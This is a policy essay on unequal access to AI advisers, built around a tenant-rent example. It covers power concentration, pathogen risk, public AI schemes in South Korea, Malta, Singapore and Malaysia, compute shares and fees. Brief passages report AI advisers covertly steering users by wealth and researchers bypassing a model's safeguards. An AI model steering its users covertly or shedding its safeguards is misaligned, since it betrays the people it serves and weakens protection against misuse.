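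Whether an adviser for every person would keep power from concentrating probably depends on the task. A legislature has to be able to check the executive's work. If a finance ministry uses a frontier model to write a 2,000-page budget, and the legislature has three days and a much weaker model to review it, the legislature can still reject the budget but may not find the problems that would justify doing so. Judges also have to test the government's arguments, though good advisers on both sides of a case could do much of this for them. Campaign advice mostly helps a party relative to its rivals, so it would tilt elections if only the governing party had it, but the advantages would largely cancel out if every party did.

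Cowen also worried that legislators would leak what they learned. Giving every legislator the same model as the intelligence agencies, but without the classified files, would help. A committee with security clearance could use the model with those files. This would not be enough if the model itself were dangerous, for example because it could help design a biological weapon.

### Wide access also helps people who want to do harm

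If one person in a million would use AI to try to kill as many people as possible, 1,000 vetted users would probably include no such person, but a billion users would include about 1,000. Most would fail, but one success in creating a pathogen could be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours accepts that this risk would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. Krier accepts that nobody can bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen, and he leaves this problem to the state.

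If access is restricted to a single holder, that holder is less likely to be malicious than the worst of a billion users, but could do more damage and would be harder to stop. 80,000 Hours points out that competing to become that holder could also lead rivals to take greater risks.

Much useful advice does not require this choice, since an adviser can explain a lease or organise the bar's neighbours without being able to design a pathogen. But one general model may be able to do both, and then only its safeguards prevent it from helping with the pathogen. Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove all of its safeguards.

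Giving defenders a head start, as with Mythos, works for flaws that people can repair quickly. It would work less well for a new pathogen, because vaccinating everyone takes much longer than updating software.

### Facts and values in dispute

Krier and the people who worry about concentrated power disagree partly about facts, such as whether competition will make advisers loyal. Krier expects users to identify and abandon disloyal advisers quickly, because switching will take almost no effort. But Priyanshu and colleagues found steering by wealth that a single user would struggle to detect, which suggests that users won't identify disloyal advisers so quickly.

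It is also unclear whether a company bargaining with many people keeps getting better terms as it spends more on AI. Researchers could test this by having the AI delegates of 100 people bargain with one company's delegate, then raising the company's computing budget to see whether its terms keep improving.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose AI made everyone twice as rich but halved ordinary people's influence over their government. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might welcome this. 80,000 Hours gives weight to the view that political power matters in itself, although it accepts that a powerful few might let everyone else live in comfort.

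People also differ over which disaster they would rather risk. Two people could agree that wide access to a model makes an engineered pandemic one percentage point more likely and a permanent dictatorship one percentage point less likely, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

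## Which measures could share or balance the advantage?

Several governments now offer people free or subsidised AI advisers. These schemes help most when people would otherwise have no capable adviser. They help less when someone with a basic adviser faces a company with a better one, because the company's lead often comes from its data as well as its model. Seeing the same facts as the company may help that person more than a better chatbot would.

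### A tenant with a free adviser

Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month, and her landlord asks for $1,650 when the lease comes up for renewal. Other landlords nearby advertise similar flats at $1,650 but usually settle for $1,560. Her landlord owns 500 flats in the area, so its premium adviser can look up what its own tenants agreed to pay. Her free adviser can see only the advertised rents, so it tells her that $1,650 is normal.

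She has more room to bargain than she thinks. If she leaves, the flat will stand empty for a month and the landlord will then let it for $1,560, an average of $1,430 a month over the year. If moving costs her $1,200, a similar flat elsewhere will cost her $1,660 a month with that expense spread over the year. Any rent between $1,430 and $1,660 therefore leaves both of them better off than if she moved out. If she doesn't know this, she will probably pay close to $1,650.

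### Giving everyone an adviser

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen has a right to a capable AI delegate as a matter of justice. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, things people need whatever they want from life, such as income and basic liberties. The delegate would have to be good enough to make a real difference, and people would have to be able to use it effectively, though others could still buy better ones. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether a government should provide a public delegate or subsidise private ones.

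South Korea is taking the first route. Its AI for All service opens on 15 December 2026 with a chatbot that helps with taxes and official certificates, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. Stan (2026) reports in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that the plan also includes a delegate that finds benefits and files applications. One operator will offer help by phone and text message to people who rarely use apps.

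The government has budgeted 250 billion won for 2027, including 170 billion to lease 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Segye Ilbo's *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI*. 24tv.ua's *Южная Корея сделает искусственный интеллект бесплатным для всех 52 миллионов граждан* puts the total budget at about €3 per resident. The operators must also invest their own money.

Other countries pay for or negotiate access to commercial products, usually for people who take a course. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* explains that Malta's scheme gives people a year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month. The table compares Malta's scheme with the Korean service and with schemes described in Lianhe Zaobao's *满18岁公民报读精选AI课程 可获六个月免费订阅ChatGPT等工具* and *Budget 2027*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

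| Country | What people get | Who qualifies | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Unlimited use of a public chatbot | Everyone | 52 million residents |
| Malta | One year of ChatGPT Plus | Residents who finish a course | About 32,000 had finished by early November 2026 |
| Singapore | Six months of one of five AI tools | Adult citizens who take a selected course | Began in September 2026 |
| Malaysia | Three months of selected AI tools | People aged 18 to 30 who finish courses | 100,000 subscriptions in 2026 and another 100,000 in 2027 |

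In Malta, more than 29,000 people registered for and started the "AI għal Kulħadd" course in the first seven weeks (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme*, 2026). About 50,000 had applied by early November (Illum, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). The 32,000 who had finished the course were only about 6% of the population. A course may teach people to use the adviser better, but it puts off those with little time or confidence, who may need the help most.

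These figures count applications and completed courses, so they do not measure whether anyone got a better rent or claimed a benefit they had missed. If more people qualify than there are subscriptions, Malaysia could find out fairly cheaply by choosing recipients by lottery and comparing how they do with how the others do.

The case for subsidies is strongest where incomes are low. AI Governance for All's *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a United Nations target for broadband, under which a basic service should cost at most 2% of average national income. By that standard, a $20 monthly subscription is affordable only where average income is at least $12,000 a year, and a $200 one only where it is at least $120,000. The article finds that no country reaches the higher threshold and that the poorest tenth of Americans cannot afford either subscription. The analysis overstates the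 exclusion because it leaves out free chatbots and cheap open-weight models, but it does show who can pay for the premium tier.

A basic public chatbot would not change the tenant's rent, because she already has a free adviser. A subsidised subscription to a stronger model might, because she could learn from it that an empty flat would cost the landlord a month's rent, and use its advice to refuse the increase. If refusing got the rent down to $1,600, she would save $600 a year, but she would still be guessing what similar flats really cost.

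The Korean service could also help her seek rent support. The version led by the telecoms company KT is meant to explain who qualifies for rent support for young people and how to apply, according to 심 in *KT '모두의 AI', 국산 AI 연합으로 생활 서비스 연결…12월 정식 출시*. This support would help her pay the $1,650 but would not improve her position against the landlord.

### One provider or several?

Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that guarantees access through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Malta's scheme is open to this objection. After a free year, users will be used to ChatGPT and have a history of chats there, so many may start paying. The Maltese government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, calling it commercially sensitive, and has offered only to show it in confidence to an opposition member of parliament. Voters therefore cannot see what the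 country is paying or has promised.

Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other sources of help to rely most on AI, which would make them the most vulnerable to a fault or an interruption. By contrast, a tenant with a lawyer in the family can ask that relative when the AI adviser is wrong.

South Korea chose three competing groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and the messaging company Kakao, from six applicants. It requires at least half the AI models in the service to be Korean, and at least 30% of the service's model use to go to Korean models from other companies, according to Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*. These rules spread the money but put off Naver, one of the country's strongest developers, which reportedly worried about the tight schedule and about having to use rivals' models, according to The Korea Times' *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums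 selected for free AI service for public* (2026).

The preference for Korean models may also leave users with a weaker service. South Korea's science minister said the service reached almost 90% of the standard of some paid foreign products, but there was no public test that would let users check. SK Telecom's chief executive justified accepting a weaker model by saying that daily life could come to a halt if another country cut off access. The American directive of June 2026 makes that worry easier to understand.

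Vouchers would let people choose for themselves. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has suggested them, according to *Coreea de Sud oferă inteligență artificială gratuită populației*. If the government divided its 2027 budget equally, each resident would get €3, enough for about five days of ChatGPT Plus or, at the list price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, more than 400 lease reviews like the one described earlier. A small voucher could therefore buy plenty of basic advice but very little of the best advice.

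A public adviser also creates conflicts of interest that a private one does not. Someone appealing against a refused benefit would be consulting a service the government pays for, and their questions could show the government where the appeal is weak. A tenant with a private landlord has less reason to worry about this than one who rents from the city. 24tv.ua also mentions the risk that people will treat the assistant's mistakes about benefits as official decisions.

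### Shares of computing power

A government could also give people computing power and let them decide what to run on it. In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a version of this called "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a share of a future model's capacity and could use it, sell it or give it away.

The Korean government is providing 512 B200 chips this year. According to Nvidia benchmark data that Nam cites, each chip can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. Split equally among 52 million people, the 512 chips would give each person less than one second of a chip's time a day, or about 8,500 tokens. That is enough for one lease review if people spread their use evenly over 24 hours.

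After allowing for peak hours, Nam calculates that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day if each asked four questions and got short answers. A delegate that used 100,000 tokens to find a benefit and fill in the forms would do 50 times as much work per person. On the same assumptions, all 512 chips could handle about 740,000 such applications a day. That would probably be enough for a task that most people face a few times a year, but far too little for a delegate that works all day for everyone. The largest Korean models would also produce fewer tokens per chip.

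If people could sell their shares, many who needed cash would do so, probably to companies such as the landlord. If they could not, unused shares would go to waste. Sharp and colleagues add that a duty to redistribute computing power could divert it from large projects that benefit everyone, such as the search for a new drug.

More computing power would not help the tenant much either. She has one lease to review, and running a hundred copies of her adviser would not supply the signed rents it lacks.

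### A minimum standard

Guaranteed access to a free adviser helps little if its advice is poor. Sharp and colleagues ask how good a free adviser must be to give people a meaningful baseline. The answer depends on whether the standard stays fixed or rises as the best models improve.

A fixed standard might require an adviser to find at least 95% of the unlawful clauses in a set of test leases. That standard would soon be cheap to meet, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. A moving standard, such as "no more than six months behind the best model", could keep getting more expensive to meet, because the best models often cost more to run than their predecessors.

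A fixed minimum standard for advisers suits tasks that do not get harder, such as explaining a lease. For a lawsuit or a negotiation, where the other side's adviser keeps improving, a standard that rises over time is better. Either could fail if developers trained their products to pass the test and neglected everything else. Banning the sale of advisers below the standard could leave some people with none.

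The tenant's adviser might already be able to find any unlawful clause, but her lease has none. A minimum standard would therefore leave her rent at $1,650 unless it also required access to good rental data.

A government could also close the gap by limiting how capable the landlord's adviser may be. Sharp and colleagues object that caps on the power of AI agents could hold back innovation. Tenants could lose too, because customers who pay for the best models help fund their development, and much of what only the landlord can afford today will be nearly free in a year or two.

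### Telling people about the gap, or matching their agents

People who had the weaker model in Project Deal showed little sign of noticing, so another possibility is for platforms to tell them. Before a negotiation, a platform could tell a user, for example, that delegates like hers paid 6% more, on average, when they faced delegates like the other side's. For this to be useful, such gaps would first have to be measured reliably.

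A label would be difficult to get right because good instructions or better data can matter more than a more capable model. The landlord may also use its premium adviser only internally and send the tenant an ordinary letter. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents identify their purpose and the person they act for, but this would not reveal how good the agents are or whether someone is privately using one for advice.

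If the label worked, it would help the tenant only as far as she could act on it. With up to $1,080 a year at stake, paying $20 for one month of a better adviser might be sensible. She could also take the offer to a tenants' association, which may know what other people pay.

Digital credentials could go further and let delegates deal only with others of similar ability. This might work on a marketplace that runs both delegates and can check which models they use. Elsewhere, a landlord could present a weak delegate that secretly takes instructions from a much stronger one. The credential would also have to cover the data and people behind the delegate, as well as the model.

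Matching could also leave weaker users with fewer choices. Suppose 80 of 100 landlords use premium delegates. A tenant with a basic delegate could then negotiate with only the other 20, which would make it harder to find another flat and so weaken her bargaining position with any one landlord. If she wanted a flat from one of the 80, she might have to accept the posted rent. Letting her negotiate in person with a premium delegate would bring back the original imbalance.

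### Limits on mass use

Some harm comes from how many letters, claims or applications an AI can produce. Sharp and colleagues mention swarms of agents that could overwhelm a public consultation. A government can respond by capping how much each person submits or by charging a fee for each submission.

In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications at six a year per lead researcher, after some scientists sent in large numbers of them, apparently with the help of AI. The agency can enforce this cap fairly easily because it knows who the researchers are, but enforcement is much harder when anyone can take part under any name. In 2017, the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One student had submitted over 7 million under invented names.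 A cap would have required proof of identity, and in other settings that requirement might deter people such as a tenant who wants to complain about her landlord without risking her lease.

A refundable fee can discourage weak claims without requiring the court to count anyone's submissions. Suppose a company uses AI to file 10,000 debt claims at a cost of $2 each. It wins only 5% of them but collects $500 for each win, so it makes an average profit of $23 per claim. Now suppose the court charges $30 per claim and returns the money if the claim succeeds. The company would lose an average of $28.50 per claim in fees, turning its profit into a loss of $5.50. A tenant with an 80% chance of recovering a $1,000 deposit would lose an average of only $6 in fees. The court would still have to waive the fee for people who can't afford it.

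The court could adjust the fee if AI changed the odds of winning, but no fee can perfectly separate good claims from bad ones. A company with a 20% chance of winning would still profit from filing, and a tenant with a strong moral case but little evidence might give up.

Neither a cap nor a fee would change the tenant's renewal, since the landlord needs to send her only one letter. Either could matter if the landlord started automatically filing eviction cases against hundreds of tenants, each of whom had to respond before a deadline. But a cap on letters could also stop a tenants' association from helping all 500 households at once.

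### Better data and more offers

A public record of the rents people actually sign for would help the tenant most directly. If she could show that similar flats let for $1,560, the landlord would have little reason to expect her to pay $1,650. Settling at $1,560 would save her $90 a month. Similarly, KT's service is due to show people looking for a home actual transaction prices beside the properties it finds.

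Publishing prices can also help sellers to coordinate. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing actual prices for ready-mixed concrete in the 1990s, prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, apparently because the few suppliers could now see who was giving discounts. The risk is lower in a city with thousands of landlords, but a city where a few companies own most flats might prefer to publish neighbourhood averages after a delay. The laws on rental pricing software address the same risk.

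Her adviser could also search every listing site for other flats. Suppose it finds a similar one at $1,520 a month. The cost of moving brings that to $1,620 a month over the first year, so she can credibly refuse to pay $1,650. This only works if the sites allow the adviser to search them.

Interoperability normally means that companies open their systems to one another. Pattison and colleagues argue that AI agents could provide it from the user's side, because an agent can use several services on its user's behalf without waiting for the companies to connect them. In their view, the agent needs no new right of access, since it only exercises a right its user already has.

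The law has largely favoured platforms. In 2000, an American court barred an auction-comparison company from collecting eBay's listings, although the company's software generated only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites keep adding barriers and developers keep finding ways around them. A right of access would save some of that effort, but websites would still need a defence against criminals who pose as someone's delegate.

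A right to move personal data from one company to another would help people change advisers. European law has given people such a right since 2018. It covers data they provided but generally not what a company has inferred about them, and those inferences may be much of what makes a long-used adviser helpful. People may also mistakenly give a complete copy of their finances to a fraudulent adviser. The tenant's most useful record might be five years of rent paid on time, which could persuade another landlord to accept her.

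None of this helps much during a severe housing shortage. If ten people are ready to move in tomorrow at $1,650, the landlord loses nothing by letting her go, and even the best adviser cannot get her a lower rent. She would need a legal limit on rents or more flats to choose from.

### Sharing between states

A country without strong AI of its own could receive access to a model, a copy of one, the chips to run it or a share of the profits. These differ in how much control the giver keeps:

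| What the other state shares | Can it stop later? | Main security problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Yes, at any time | The operator may see sensitive questions |
| A copy of the model | No | Users can remove its safeguards, and the copy may leak |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | The recipient can use them for other purposes |
| Profits | Only future payments | Few, but the money may not reach the public |

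The way of sharing AI that is safest for the provider often gives the recipient the least secure access. Online access lets a developer block dangerous requests, but it also lets a government cut off a whole country, as vetted access to Mythos showed. Sharp and colleagues foresee a compromise in which states sell "export versions" of their agents with weaker planning or less autonomy, which would widen access but preserve the sellers' lead.

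A leading state may still have reasons to share. It gains customers and influence, and a country that can rent a good model has less need to build a rival. Sharing could also be part of a bargain over safety. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Recipients can misuse such help. India, which never joined the treaty, made plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 using a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A model is easier to copy than a reactor and harder to inspect, so a bargain over AI safety would probably start with access that the supplier can withdraw.

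Sharing money avoids most of these security problems. In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. If the industry earned $1 trillion a year and gave away 2%, that would provide $5 for each of 4 billion people, somewhat more than South Korea plans to spend per resident on its public service. Companies risk little by making the promise while such profits are unlikely, but they will have strong reasons to get out of it if the profits arrive.

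Sharing models internationally would change the tenant's rent only if her country had no capable adviser in her language. Even then, a shared model would need information about local law and rents to give her useful advice.

### Harm without a clear wrong

If all 500 tenants pay $90 a month more than they would have with good information, the landlord gains $540,000 a year. It has not lied, broken a lease or made a deal with its competitors, and every tenant has agreed to the rent. Sharp and colleagues point out that existing law is poorly suited to harm that builds up from many small disadvantages without one clearly defined wrong. A tenant might also lose $50 on an insurance policy and $1,000 in a salary negotiation, each to a different company.

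A city could regulate the result of bargaining by requiring landlords to offer the same rent for the same type of flat. A landlord with a better adviser could then no longer charge more to tenants who bargain badly. The landlord might charge everyone $1,600, which would help tenants who had been paying $1,650 and hurt those who had bargained down to $1,560. Such a rule doesn't require a court to find fault, but it reduces the reward for good advice.

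Timing is another difficulty. Sharp and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well until people and companies have come to depend on it. Small trials can provide some of that knowledge earlier. For example, a city could give a random half of its volunteers an adviser with access to the rents in signed leases, give the other half an ordinary chatbot, and compare the two groups' rents at the next renewal.
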